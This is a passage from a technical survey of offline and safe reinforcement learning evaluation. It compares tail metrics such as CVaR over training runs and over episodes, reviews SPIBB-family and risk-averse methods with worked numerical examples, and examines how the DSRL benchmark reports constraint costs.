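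where the total is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. The true environment then lies in Ξ with probability at least 1 − δ. For the gridworld with 25 states and four actions, δ = 0.05 and 100 observations of an action, the permitted difference is about 0.72. Two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 in this sense, and the formula exceeds 2 for any action with 12 observations or fewer. For such an action, the set includes environments in which it leads anywhere at all. Getting the difference down to 0.1 takes more than 5,000 observations of each action in each state. The worst case over such a set can be so pessimistic that it is useless as a target. In Laroche and colleagues' gridworld, a method that maximised it stayed in the middle of the board, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal.

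The worst value is also the wrong quantity to compare when claiming that a policy is safe relative to a baseline. Suppose only three environments are plausible. The baseline is worth 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 in them, and the new policy is worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.3. The new policy's worst value (0.25) is higher than the baseline's (0.2), but in the third environment it is worth 0.2 less than the baseline. Laroche et al. and Nadjahi et al. avoid this problem by comparing the two policies within each environment. They require ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ for every M in Ξ, and in this example the condition fails for any ζ below 0.2.

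CVaR is also a worst case, though a milder one. The 10%-CVaR is the lowest mean that reweighting the outcomes can produce if no outcome becomes more than ten times as likely. In the ten-run example, each run has a probability of 0.1, so the worst reweighting puts all the probability on the run at −1.8. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) use this equivalence in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* to argue that a policy with a good CVaR should still perform well under certain changes in the environment. However, reweighting cannot make an outcome possible if its probability was zero, whereas Ξ can include transitions that never occurred in the log.

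### A tail over runs or over episodes

Readers can interpret a 10%-CVaR, the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, only if they know what counts as an outcome. In the work on safe policy improvement, each outcome is the expected return of the policy produced by one training run, so the CVaR measures the risk that training yields a bad policy. In other papers, the outcomes are the returns from many episodes of a single trained policy, and the CVaR measures the risk that this policy performs badly in a given episode.

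Two hypothetical algorithms show how far these measures can differ. A researcher trains ten policies with each algorithm and runs every policy for ten episodes. With algorithm A, nine policies earn 100 in every episode and one earns 0 in every episode. With algorithm B, every policy earns 100 in nine episodes and 0 in the tenth.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 100 episodes | 90 | 90 |
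| 10%-CVaR of all 100 episodes pooled | 0 | 0 |
| 10%-CVaR over runs | 0 | 90 |
| 10%-CVaR over episodes, averaged over runs | 90 | 0 |

Both algorithms produce the same pooled outcomes (ninety 100s and ten 0s), so no statistic of the pooled list can distinguish them. The other two rows have opposite values. If a company installs one policy on 1,000 devices, there is a 10% chance with algorithm A that all of them fail every day, while with algorithm B about 100 fail on any given day. A single supervised trial would expose A's bad policy, and the company could train another. One trial of a policy from B will probably look fine, and a new policy from the same algorithm would have the same fault.

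Chan and colleagues call the two tails "risk across runs" and "risk across fixed-policy rollouts" (a rollout is one execution of a policy). They measure dispersion separately, using the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the ten-run example this range is 0.25, and it would still be 0.25 if the worst run had scored 0.1 instead of −1.8. They tested five algorithms on simulated robots and four on 60 Atari games, all trained online, and found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses two of their measures, applying CVaR to the rollouts of each trained policy and the interquartile range to differences between training runs. Both could miss a rare failed run, because the interquartile range leaves out the extremes and CVaR describes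 one policy at a time.

Some worst-case metrics are computed over samples from a distribution of estimates rather than over runs or episodes. *Probabilistic Offline Policy Ranking with Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Da, Jenkins and colleagues, 2023) ranks candidate policies by how closely they imitate an expert. For each policy, it estimates the probability θ that the policy acts as the expert would, draws 500 samples from the distribution of plausible values of θ, and uses the lowest 5% for its worst-case comparison. The paper argues that this can separate policies with similar means. But the low samples are pessimistic estimates of a single average, θ, not bad episodes. More expert data would usually narrow the distribution and raise its lower tail without making the policy's worst episodes any better.

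### Risk-averse offline methods

Several offline methods are designed to directly improve returns in the worst episodes. Armengol Urpí and colleagues call their method, O-RAAC, the first fully offline method of this kind. It replaces the usual Q-function with a network that estimates the whole distribution of returns after each action, and it scores the action by the average of the lowest tenth of that distribution. A second network imitates the logged actions, and O-RAAC can alter the imitated action only by a limited amount, which keeps the policy near the data.

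A small example with a simulated car, trained without the offline restriction, shows the effect of such an objective. The car loses 10 points per time step until it reaches its goal. On each step above the speed limit, it also has a one-in-five chance of losing 25. The risk-neutral method drove as fast as possible and earned 79.8 on average, but only 15.6 on average in its worst tenth of episodes (its 10%-CVaR). It spent 13 steps above the limit, so it received 2.6 penalties in an average episode and about 5.4 in the worst tenth. The risk-averse method stayed under the limit, so almost nothing in its episodes was random, and its mean and 10%-CVaR were both 48.0. Its mean was 40% lower than the risk-neutral method's, but its 10%-CVaR was about three times as high.

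The trade between mean return and worst-case return was much better in one of the offline tests. The standard D4RL robot tasks are deterministic, so Armengol Urpí and colleagues added random penalties to create a risk worth measuring. In HalfCheetah, each step above a speed threshold had a 0.1 probability of a 70-point penalty. On the medium dataset, the behaviour policy had a mean of 344 and a 10%-CVaR of 9, while O-RAAC had a 4% lower mean of 331 and a CVaR of 214. The behaviour policy's figures are approximate because the data did not mark where episodes began, so the researchers had to cut the log into blocks of 200 steps.

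Ma and colleagues' method, CODAC, also learns a distribution of returns, but it lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the log. In one of their tests, a point moves to a goal past a danger zone, where it occasionally receives a large penalty. They ran each policy for 100 episodes, averaged the worst ten, then averaged that figure over five seeds.

| Method | Median | Mean | 10%-CVaR over episodes | Steps in the danger zone |
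|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, trained for CVaR | −4.89 | −6.05 | −14.73 | 0 |
| CODAC, trained for the mean | −4.05 | −8.60 | −51.96 | 108.3 |
| CQL (risk-neutral) | −4.18 | −7.51 | −43.44 | 93.4 |
| O-RAAC | −4.55 | −10.67 | −64.12 | 138.7 |

Risk-averse CODAC has the worst median but the best mean. The mean is one tenth of the 10%-CVaR plus nine tenths of the average over the remaining episodes, so we can calculate that average from the table. In the better 90% of episodes, CQL averages −3.5 and risk-averse CODAC averages −5.1, because the detour takes time. CQL therefore scores 1.6 points higher on average in those episodes, but about 29 points lower in the worst 10%.

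Training for the tail doesn't always improve it. On a walking robot with medium-quality data, CODAC had a 10%-CVaR of 1,159 when trained for the mean and 902 when trained for CVaR, while CQL had 1,344. Ma and colleagues suspect that CVaR estimates have a higher variance and make training unstable. They also found that mean and CVaR seemed to be correlated on many of these datasets, which makes the mean a reasonable training target there even if the goal is to improve the tail. Similarly, in Armengol Urpí and colleagues' HalfCheetah results, O-RAAC reached a 10%-CVaR of 252 when trained for the worst 25%, better than the 214 when trained for the worst 10%.

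All these figures measure the tail over episodes and then average it over runs, so an algorithm like A above would score 90. Only the spread between seeds shows how much the trained policies differ. On HalfCheetah's expert data, O-RAAC's 10%-CVaR over episodes averaged 595 with a standard deviation of 191, so some training runs evidently produced riskier policies than others. Five seeds are too few to estimate a tail over runs.

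Moghimi and Ku (2025) raise a different objection in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*. O-RAAC and CODAC apply CVaR afresh in every state, which need not produce the best CVaR for whole episodes. Suppose that 90% of episodes return 100, and a machine breaks down in the other 10%. After a breakdown, the policy can take a safe option that returns 10 or a gamble that returns 40 or 0 with equal probability. The breakdowns are the worst tenth of episodes, so the 10%-CVaR over whole episodes is 20 with the gamble and 10 with the safe option. A method that recomputes the 10%-CVaR after the breakdown values the gamble at 0 and picks the safe option. It therefore gets the lower CVaR over whole episodes, which is the measure a paper on the method would report. Moghimi and Ku instead optimise the risk of the return from the start of the episode, and report better results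 than existing risk-sensitive methods.

Newer methods still use CVaR, and some also keep the state-by-state objective. *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2025) trains a more flexible type of policy to imitate the data and raise the CVaR in each logged state. It reports consistent gains in 10%-CVaR on the D4RL tasks with random penalties, with competitive mean returns on most of them. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a better mean and 10%-CVaR than CODAC on an inventory management task, using ten seeds, but this result covers a single task on which both methods were tuned.

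### How noisy evaluation lowers the tail

Measuring the tail over runs requires each policy's expected return, which experimenters usually estimate from a limited number of episodes. The errors average out in the mean but not in the tail, because the lowest scores disproportionately belong to policies that were unlucky in evaluation. In Laroche and colleagues' helicopter experiment, for example, the baseline policy is fixed, so its 10%-CVaR differs from its mean only because the evaluations are inexact.

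If the errors follow a normal distribution and there are many runs, the measured 10%-CVaR of identical policies lies 1.755 standard errors below their true value, and the 1%-CVaR lies 2.665 standard errors below it. Every "run" in this table is the same policy, with a true value of 100 and, as in the earlier example, a standard deviation of 20 between episodes.

| Episodes per run | Standard error | Measured 10%-CVaR | Measured 1%-CVaR |
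|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 88.9 | 83.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 96.5 | 94.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 98.9 | 98.3 |

With ten episodes per run, a procedure that always returns the baseline policy appears to perform 11% worse than the baseline in the worst tenth of runs. Adding more runs doesn't correct this error, but only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong value.

Evaluating the baseline in the same noisy way and comparing the two tails is better than comparing with the baseline's exact value, but it still makes a risky algorithm look safer than it is. Suppose the true performance of an algorithm's policies has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. Their true 10%-CVaR is 91.2, a shortfall of 8.8 against the baseline's 100. With ten episodes per run, evaluation noise adds a variance of 40, so the combined standard deviation is √(25 + 40) = 8.1 and the measured 10%-CVaR is 85.9. The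 baseline's measured 10%-CVaR is 88.9, so the apparent shortfall is only 3.0.

Running the lowest-scoring tenth of the policies again on fresh episodes gives a second estimate, which is too high on average, whereas the first is too low. The fresh scores are unbiased for those policies, but some of them scored low the first time by chance and aren't among the true worst tenth. On average, the true 10%-CVaR of the trained policies lies between the two estimates.

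A tail over episodes doesn't have this problem, because each episode's return is the outcome itself, not an estimate of something else.

### Judging by the tail alone

The case for ranking algorithms by their worst outcomes is strongest when an organisation gets one attempt and can't undo a failure. An algorithm with a good mean can still have disastrous runs, as in the ten-run example, and the good runs don't compensate the people affected by a bad one.

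Tail metrics can favor a procedure that learns nothing. One that ignores the data and returns the baseline policy gets a score of exactly 0 in every run, so its minimum, percentiles and CVaR at every level are all 0. Its 10%-CVaR is better than the ten-run algorithm's −1.8, and better than that of any algorithm whose worst tenth of runs averages even slightly below the baseline. Its mean is also 0, compared with 0.40 for the ten-run algorithm.

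Nadjahi and colleagues' method makes this trade explicit. They object that SPIBB's all-or-nothing rule for copying the baseline may be too conservative. Their version gives the policy a budget ε in each state for departing from the baseline, and changes to poorly documented actions use up more of it. For a policy that also meets a condition on its estimated advantage over the baseline, they prove that with high probability the loss is at most

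$$\frac{\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where V_max is the largest possible return. With V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, a budget of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 0.2. A budget of zero guarantees no loss at all, and it also forces the policy to equal the baseline wherever the data leave any uncertainty, which is everywhere in a finite log.

Moghimi and Ku discuss the related problem of "blindness to success". If the nine good runs in the example had all reached the optimum, the mean would rise from 0.40 to 0.72 and the 10%-CVaR would still be −1.8. One of the alternatives they describe is a weighted average of the two,

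$$\omega \cdot \text{mean} + (1-\omega) \cdot \text{CVaR},$$

with ω between 0 and 1. The ten-run algorithm scores 0.4ω − 1.8(1 − ω), which is positive only if ω is above 0.82. Someone who gives the worst tenth of runs more than 18% of the weight, on top of its share in the mean, should keep the baseline. The formula doesn't determine the right weight, and a paper that reports only the combined score hides the choice from readers who would weigh the two differently. Reporting the mean and the tail separately lets them apply their own.

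A method can have the best tail performance in a comparison and still spend a lot of time in danger. In Ma and colleagues' harder navigation test, which used a four-legged robot, risk-averse CODAC had the best 10%-CVaR over episodes of any method, but it spent about 348 time steps in the danger zone over 100 episodes.

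## What safe policy improvement experiments found

Research on safe policy improvement relies heavily on the worst results across training runs, because its test problems are small enough for researchers to train a policy thousands of times. Experiments usually follow the 2019 evaluation of SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping).

### How SPIBB works

SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state of the log. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, SPIBB gives it the same probability as the baseline does. The rest of the probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data. Laroche and colleagues illustrate the rule with one state and four actions:

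| Action | Estimated value | Seen at least N times | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimated value, but SPIBB doesn't change its probability because there is too little data on it. The relaxed version can lower the probability of an action with too little data but can't raise it, so it reduces the probability of action 1 to zero.

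For the strict version, Laroche and colleagues prove that the percentile criterion holds with a margin of

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\rho(\pi,\hat M) - \rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\big),$$

where M̂ is the environment estimated from the log and the last bracket is the improvement that the estimate predicts. In their gridworld, with δ = 0.05 and N = 10, the first term is about 181, although every return lies between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take an N of about 131 million. The experiments used values such as 10 and 20, for which the theorem rules out no loss at all. The case for SPIBB's safety at those settings is therefore experimental.

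### One gridworld, 100,000 datasets

In the gridworld, Laroche and colleagues used datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories. They repeated data generation, training and exact scoring 100,000 times, so the 1%-CVaR over runs is the average score of the 1,000 worst policies. The finite-MDP experiments ran on 100 processors for a day.

Ordinary batch learning, which estimates the environment by counting and then computes the best policy for that estimate, beat the baseline on average. But it also produced catastrophic policies fairly often, even from some very large datasets, because of actions that the baseline rarely takes. In this gridworld, a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. Suppose the goal is to the right of some square, and the log's only attempt to move left from there slipped to the right. In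 the counts, "left" always leads to the goal, while "right" leads there only about 75% of the time. The learner therefore picks "left" and usually moves away from the goal. With 20 such single observations, the chance that at least one misleads the learner in this way is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

More data can temporarily make ordinary learning perform worse. The learner assumed the lowest possible value for any action missing from the dataset, so it avoided those actions. As the dataset grows, some of them appear once or twice and begin to look attractive. This probably explains why average performance did not rise steadily with dataset size. The dips disappeared when Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a uniformly random policy, which tries every action often. Ordinary learning was then safe from 100 trajectories onwards.

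A competing method, RaMDP (reward-adjusted MDP), subtracts a penalty of κ/√n from the reward of an action seen n times. With κ = 0.003, it had one of the two best means in the gridworld, but its 1%-CVaR showed catastrophic runs on small datasets. It also worked only in a narrow range of κ. At 0.002 it behaved much like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 it was too cautious to approach the goal. Laroche and colleagues found the right value by scoring policies in the true gridworld, which a user with only logged data could not do.

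RaMDP and the robust method that maximises the worst plausible value both include a test that returns the baseline if the new policy can't be shown to be safe. No new policy passed the test, so Laroche and colleagues reported both methods' results without it. With the test in place, both methods would have scored exactly 0 in every run. High-confidence policy improvement, which checks candidate policies on held-out data, was nearly safe in the gridworld, but its best-performing setting corresponds to a confidence of only 10%.

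Relaxed SPIBB kept its 1%-CVaR above the baseline. The strict version fell slightly below it when N was low and there were only ten trajectories. At N = 20 both were safe, and they came close to the optimum on large datasets. The relaxed version did better, despite lacking a proof, because the baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions. An action that the baseline rarely takes is therefore usually a poor one, and dropping it usually helps. With randomly collected data, this advantage disappeared and the strict version was slightly ahead. Neither version was completely safe on that data when N was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories.

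### Baselines of graded quality

A single gridworld can't show whether a method is safe elsewhere, so Laroche and colleagues also ran another 100,000 repetitions, each in a newly generated environment with 50 states and four actions. The goal was the hardest state to reach. Each environment had nine baselines, from barely better than random (η = 0.1) to nearly optimal (η = 0.9), and datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories.

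The ranking of the algorithms depended on the baseline. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning and RaMDP had the best means and were also the safest, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. With a nearly optimal baseline, the leading methods had similar means, but only the SPIBB algorithms were safe by the 1%-CVaR. "Safe" here allows a small loss, because Laroche and colleagues accept a normalised score of −0.5 in this setting. Over the full range of baselines, RaMDP was unsafe wherever the baseline was strong or the dataset small, so testing only weak baselines would have made caution look unnecessary.

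In the gridworld, the worst 1% of runs are those with unlucky data. In this experiment, they could also come from a few environments in which a method fails almost every time, and the 1%-CVaR can't distinguish the two causes. The difference matters to an organisation because it has only one environment. Generating 100 datasets in each of 1,000 environments would separate the causes with the same number of runs.

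### The helicopter and the cost of repetition

The third test, with the simulated helicopter, needed a neural network. The helicopter starts near one corner of a square and tries to leave it near the opposite corner. It earns between −1 and 10 depending on where it leaves, or −1 if it flies too fast. Laroche and colleagues generated 20 datasets of each size and trained 15 policies on each dataset, for 300 runs per setting. They reported the 10%-CVaR, the average of the worst 30 runs. Because each dataset accounts for 15 runs, all 30 could come from two unlucky datasets.

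DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, averaged −0.5 on datasets of 10,000 transitions, and its 10%-CVaR was the worst possible. But it had averaged 1.7 in a preliminary experiment on one such dataset, so varying only the training seed on that dataset would have missed most of the problem. SPIBB-DQN, which applies the SPIBB rule to the same network, beat the baseline's mean at every N ≥ 1 but beat its 10%-CVaR only at N ≥ 8, so tuning N for the mean alone could have led to an unsafe setting.

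One run took about an hour on a graphics processor, so 100,000 runs of one algorithm at one setting would take a single processor more than 11 years. Scoring is also less exact than on the small problems, where researchers can directly measure how often a procedure fails on fresh data, down to one run in a thousand. The same measurement would take too much computing time for a large network, and success in a 50-state environment is weak evidence of how a procedure will perform with a large network.

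### Softer limits on the policy

Nadjahi and colleagues used the same design to test Soft-SPIBB, their version of SPIBB with a budget for departures from the baseline. They ran 100,000 repetitions in random environments and measured performance further into the tail, using the 0.1%-CVaR, the average of the worst 100 runs. With the budget of 2 used in the main comparison, the loss bound given earlier is 40, so here too it rules out no possible loss.

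The only change to the environments was a second goal, easier to reach than the original, added after the baseline was constructed. A baseline labelled η = 0.9 was nearly optimal for the original goal but could be far from optimal for the new one, so the scores are not comparable with those from the 2019 SPIBB experiments.

Ordinary learning and RaMDP had the highest mean performance with the strong baseline, but both were unsafe. Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on the mean and the 1%-CVaR. On the 0.1%-CVaR, Soft-SPIBB fell slightly below the baseline only when η was 0.9 and the dataset had fewer than 20 trajectories. A one-step variant of Soft-SPIBB that meets the conditions of the stronger theorem was no safer in practice and did worse on large datasets.

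In the helicopter test, again with 20 datasets and 15 trainings on each, Nadjahi and colleagues reported the following results at each method's best setting:

| Method | Mean, 3,000 transitions | 10%-CVaR, 3,000 | Mean, 10,000 transitions | 10%-CVaR, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.30 | 1.59 | 2.30 | 1.59 |
| DQN | −0.72 | −1.00 | 0.22 | −1.00 |
| RaMDP | 0.85 | −0.70 | 3.21 | 1.65 |
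| SPIBB | 3.19 | 2.37 | 3.39 | 2.46 |
| Soft-SPIBB | 3.23 | 2.38 | 3.61 | 2.69 |

With 10,000 transitions, RaMDP's true 10%-CVaR is probably below the baseline's, although its reported value of 1.65 is slightly above the baseline's 1.59. The baseline's reported CVaR is 0.71 below its mean of 2.30 entirely because of evaluation error. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is 0.71 / 1.755 = 0.40. Removing the same amount of noise from RaMDP's spread gives a true 10%-CVaR of about 1.8, roughly 0.5 below the baseline's 2.30. The same correction gives about 2.8 for SPIBB and 3.0 for Soft-SPIBB, both well above the baseline. This calculation is rough, since a policy's returns need not be normal or equally noisy, but a later experiment supports it.

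### More datasets and an unknown baseline

That experiment comes from Simão and colleagues, who asked whether SPIBB still works when it has to estimate the baseline from the log. They gave each algorithm 1,000 separate helicopter datasets instead of 20, and their evaluations were far more precise. The baseline's 10th percentile was only 0.05 below its mean of 2.27, which implies an error of about 0.04 per policy, a tenth of the earlier figure. They also reported the share of runs that beat the baseline's average:

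| Method | Share above baseline, 3,000 transitions | Share above baseline, 10,000 | Mean, 10,000 | 1st percentile, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, neural clone | 58.2% | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 100.0% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural clone | 76.0% | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Soft-SPIBB, similarity clone | 78.5% | 98.0% | 3.45 | 2.09 |
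| RaMDP | 0.6% | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double-DQN | 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

RaMDP had a higher mean score than SPIBB with a neural clone, but its worst runs scored much lower. One in eight RaMDP runs fell below the baseline, and its 1st percentile was 0.23, compared with 2.15 for SPIBB with a neural clone.

To meet the percentile criterion with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.05, a method needs at least 95% of its runs above the baseline. With 10,000 transitions, all the SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB variants in the table pass and RaMDP fails. With 3,000, only Soft-SPIBB with the true baseline passes. SPIBB with the true baseline falls short, but it might still satisfy a user who accepts a small loss. Its 1st percentile on these smaller datasets was 1.90, so it met the criterion for δ = 0.01 with a margin of ζ = 2.27 − 1.90 = 0.37.

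These results also cast doubt on part of the original helicopter comparison, in which Laroche and colleagues tried RaMDP with penalties κ of up to 0.1 and reported no success. Simão and colleagues used κ = 1 for the larger datasets and κ = 1.75 for the smaller ones. The values are not strictly equivalent because the two studies counted similar states differently, but Laroche and colleagues probably did not test large enough penalties. With the larger penalties, RaMDP's mean performance is competitive, but its tail performance is still poor.

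In random environments with 50 states, Simão and colleagues ran 250,000 repetitions and reported the 1st percentile instead of the CVaR. SPIBB did slightly better on average with an estimated baseline than with the true one. They suggest that errors in the estimate sometimes raise the probability of the best action, and that when an error does harm, the learner can often avoid the affected state. On very small datasets, SPIBB's 1st percentile was close to that of the estimated baseline, because SPIBB copies nearly all of the baseline when it has so little data. RaMDP and ordinary learning again had fairly high means but a much worse 1st percentile.

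### Pooling data across states

SPIBB needs many observations of each action in each state, and later work has tried to reduce that number. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses the fact that one unknown probability often governs many transitions. On an icy board, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. If the log contains ten moves from each of 40 squares, no square meets standard SPIBB's threshold of N = 200 observations. The parametric version pools the moves into 400 observations of the same slip probability, which is enough to meet the threshold for every square. A separate step removes actions that no optimal policy would take, whatever the probabilities are.

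Engelen and colleagues tested the methods in five small environments: a gridworld, a taxi task, Pac-Man, a resource-gathering task and a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. They ran each experiment with 1,024 seeds and reported the mean, the 10%-CVaR and the 1%-CVaR over runs. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in the gridworld and in rock-paper-scissors. Removing actions helped only in the taxi task and Pac-Man, where it reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 100.

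In some runs of the taxi, resource and rock-paper-scissors tasks, however, the learned policy performed worse than the behaviour policy, and the losses were larger with pooling than without it. Pooling makes an estimate more accurate on average, but any remaining error affects every state that shares the estimate. If 40 squares share an estimate that is too high, it is too high for all of them, whereas separate estimates would be too high for some squares and too low for others. Raising N from 200 to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors suppressed the losses and kept the saving in data.

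Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss was within the margin ζ that the theory allows, but that margin is very wide. For δ = 0.05, it is about 2,895 in the taxi task and 41 in rock-paper-scissors with N = 200. If each of the 20 rounds is worth at most one point either way, two policies can differ by at most 40 points, so any result would fall within a margin of 41. With N = 1,000, the margin falls to 19, which excludes the largest losses.

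The number of runs in the tail differs greatly between these studies:

| Study | Environments | Runs | Furthest tail measure | Runs in that tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadjahi and colleagues | Random, 50 states | 100,000 | 0.1%-CVaR | 100 |
| Nadjahi and colleagues | Helicopter | 300 | 10%-CVaR | 30 |
| Simão and colleagues | Random, 50 states | 250,000 | 1st percentile | 2,500 |
| Simão and colleagues | Helicopter | 1,000 | 1st percentile | 10 |
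| Engelen and colleagues | Five small environments | 1,024 | 1%-CVaR | 10 |

A 1%-CVaR from 1,024 runs is the average of about ten of the worst policies, so one exceptionally bad run can change it noticeably. In the 2019 gridworld experiments, the same measure was an average over 1,000 policies.

### Improving on an unsafe baseline

All of these experiments measure only return, so Galesloot and colleagues' objection about unsafe baselines applies to them too. Suppose a warehouse robot's baseline policy has a return of 100 per episode and enters a forbidden area in 2% of episodes. A new policy with a return of 110 that enters the area in 6% of episodes satisfies the percentile criterion for any ζ and would score positively in every experiment above.

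Even if the reward includes a penalty for entering the area, the new policy can still count as an improvement. With a penalty of 100, the extra visits reduce its return by 0.04 × 100 = 4 points per episode on average, so it still comes out ahead if it gains 5 points from faster deliveries. A large enough penalty would reverse the result, but choosing one means deciding how many deliveries make up for a visit to the forbidden area, and some users will want to rule out that trade altogether.

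SPIBB's rule of copying the baseline where data is scarce can add to the problem. If the baseline rarely enters a dangerous region, the log has few records of it, so SPIBB copies the baseline there, including any unsafe behavior. This is reasonable if the baseline is safe in those states, but that can't be confirmed from the log.

A shield blocks actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. A robust shield calculates this risk using the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. Galesloot and colleagues combined a robust shield with safe policy improvement and tested the combination on 1,000 new datasets per experiment. In small environments like theirs, researchers can compute both a policy's return and its exact chance of reaching an unsafe state, so the usual experiments could also report safety by adding one column to the results table.

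A shield still needs someone to specify which states are unsafe and how much risk is acceptable, and its risk estimates come from the same limited data. Suppose the log records the baseline's usual action in some state 20 times, with no accidents. The accident probability could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, so a shield with a 5% limit would block the action, and would allow it only after 59 accident-free observations. SPIBB with N = 200 would copy the baseline in both cases. When data are scarce, the two ideas of safety can therefore lead to opposite decisions, and a shielded policy may have to give up some of the baseline's return.

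## Measuring constraint costs, and how the DSRL benchmark reports them

A policy's cost varies from episode to episode, so researchers have to choose which summary of those costs to compare with the cost limit. They usually choose the mean. Other summaries of the same episodes can rank policies differently, and most published tables also average over limits, seeds or tasks before anyone checks whether a policy is safe.

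### Five measures of the same episodes

**Mean cost** is the average of the episode cost C(τ) over the evaluation episodes, and it estimates the expected cost in the constraint. **Normalised cost** divides the mean by the limit κ. Liu and colleagues define it as

$$C_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{\bar{C} + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon},$$

where C̄ is the mean cost and ε is a positive constant that prevents division by zero when the limit is 0. The calculations below ignore ε, which hardly matters for limits of 5 or more if it is small. With a limit of 0, however, a policy that never incurs any cost scores ε/ε = 1, and it fails a rule that requires a score below 1.

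The **violation rate** is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit, regardless of how far they exceed it. The **X%-CVaR of cost** is the mean cost of the highest-cost X% of episodes. It averages the highest values because a high cost is bad, whereas the CVaR of return averages the lowest.

**Zero-violation criteria** don't allow any cost. Some require an expected cost of exactly zero, and others judge each state separately. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which introduces a method named FOCAL, the state-wise function h(s) is −1 in a state without cost and 25 in a state with any cost, and a trajectory is safe only if

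$$\max_{t} h(s_t) \le 0.$$

One costly step therefore counts as much as a hundred. In the same theory, a state is infeasible if every policy starting from it eventually violates the constraint. If an episode can start in such a state, no policy can meet the criterion.

Four invented policies show how much these measures disagree. The limit is 10.

| Policy | Episode costs | Mean | Normalised cost | Violation rate | 10%-CVaR | Episodes without cost |
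|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sporadic | 0 in 90% of episodes, 90 in 10% | 9 | 0.90 | 10% | 90 | 90% |
| Steady | always 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0% | 9 | 0% |
| Frequent | 0 in 60% of episodes, 12 in 40% | 4.8 | 0.48 | 40% | 12 | 60% |
| Marginal | always 11 | 11 | 1.10 | 100% | 11 | 0% |

The sporadic and steady policies both pass with the same mean cost, but only the steady one stays within the limit in every episode. The frequent policy has the lowest mean cost of the four, but it exceeds the limit in 40% of episodes. The marginal policy is the only one that fails on mean cost, yet it has the second-best 10%-CVaR. All four fail a zero-violation criterion.

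A limit on the mean restricts the other measures only loosely. Because costs can't be negative, the 10%-CVaR is at most ten times the mean, and the sporadic policy reaches that maximum. A policy with a cost of 11 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean cost of 9.9, so it meets a limit of 10 on the mean despite a violation rate of 90%.

Rare, high-cost episodes also make the mean hard to measure. In 20 evaluation episodes, the sporadic policy has a 12% chance of incurring no cost and a 32% chance of having at least three high-cost episodes, which would raise the measured mean to 13.5 or more and classify the policy as unsafe.

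### The DSRL protocol

DSRL has 38 tasks from three simulators. Safety Gymnasium provides 21, in which simple robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects, drive in circles or run under a speed limit. Eight come from BulletSafetyGym, which has similar tasks with shorter episodes, and nine from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Liu and colleagues tested seven methods. Two are forms of behavioural cloning. BC-All imitates every logged trajectory, while BC-Safe imitates only those within the cost limit. Another is the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that takes a target return and a target cost as inputs.

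DSRL tests each method on each task under three cost limits: 10, 20 and 40 in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium. It uses three seeds per limit and 20 evaluation episodes for each combination of limit and seed, so the normalised reward and cost in the results table are averages over 180 episodes. A method counts as safe if its average normalised cost is below 1, and the safe method with the highest reward ranks first on that task.

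On PointGoal1, where a small robot has to reach a goal among hazards, the rule works out as follows.

| Method | Reward | Normalised cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR-Lag | 0.74 | 1.18 | unsafe |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.71 | 0.98 | safe, highest reward |
| CDT | 0.69 | 1.12 | unsafe |
| BC-All | 0.65 | 0.95 | safe |
| CPQ | 0.57 | 0.35 | safe |
| COptiDICE | 0.49 | 1.66 | unsafe |
| BC-Safe | 0.43 | 0.54 | safe |

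The rule gives no credit for a margin below the limit, so it favours methods that use nearly all of their allowance. BCQ-Lag wins with a cost of 0.98, and a slightly different set of episodes could have disqualified it. The 2023 table has no measure of spread to show how likely this was.

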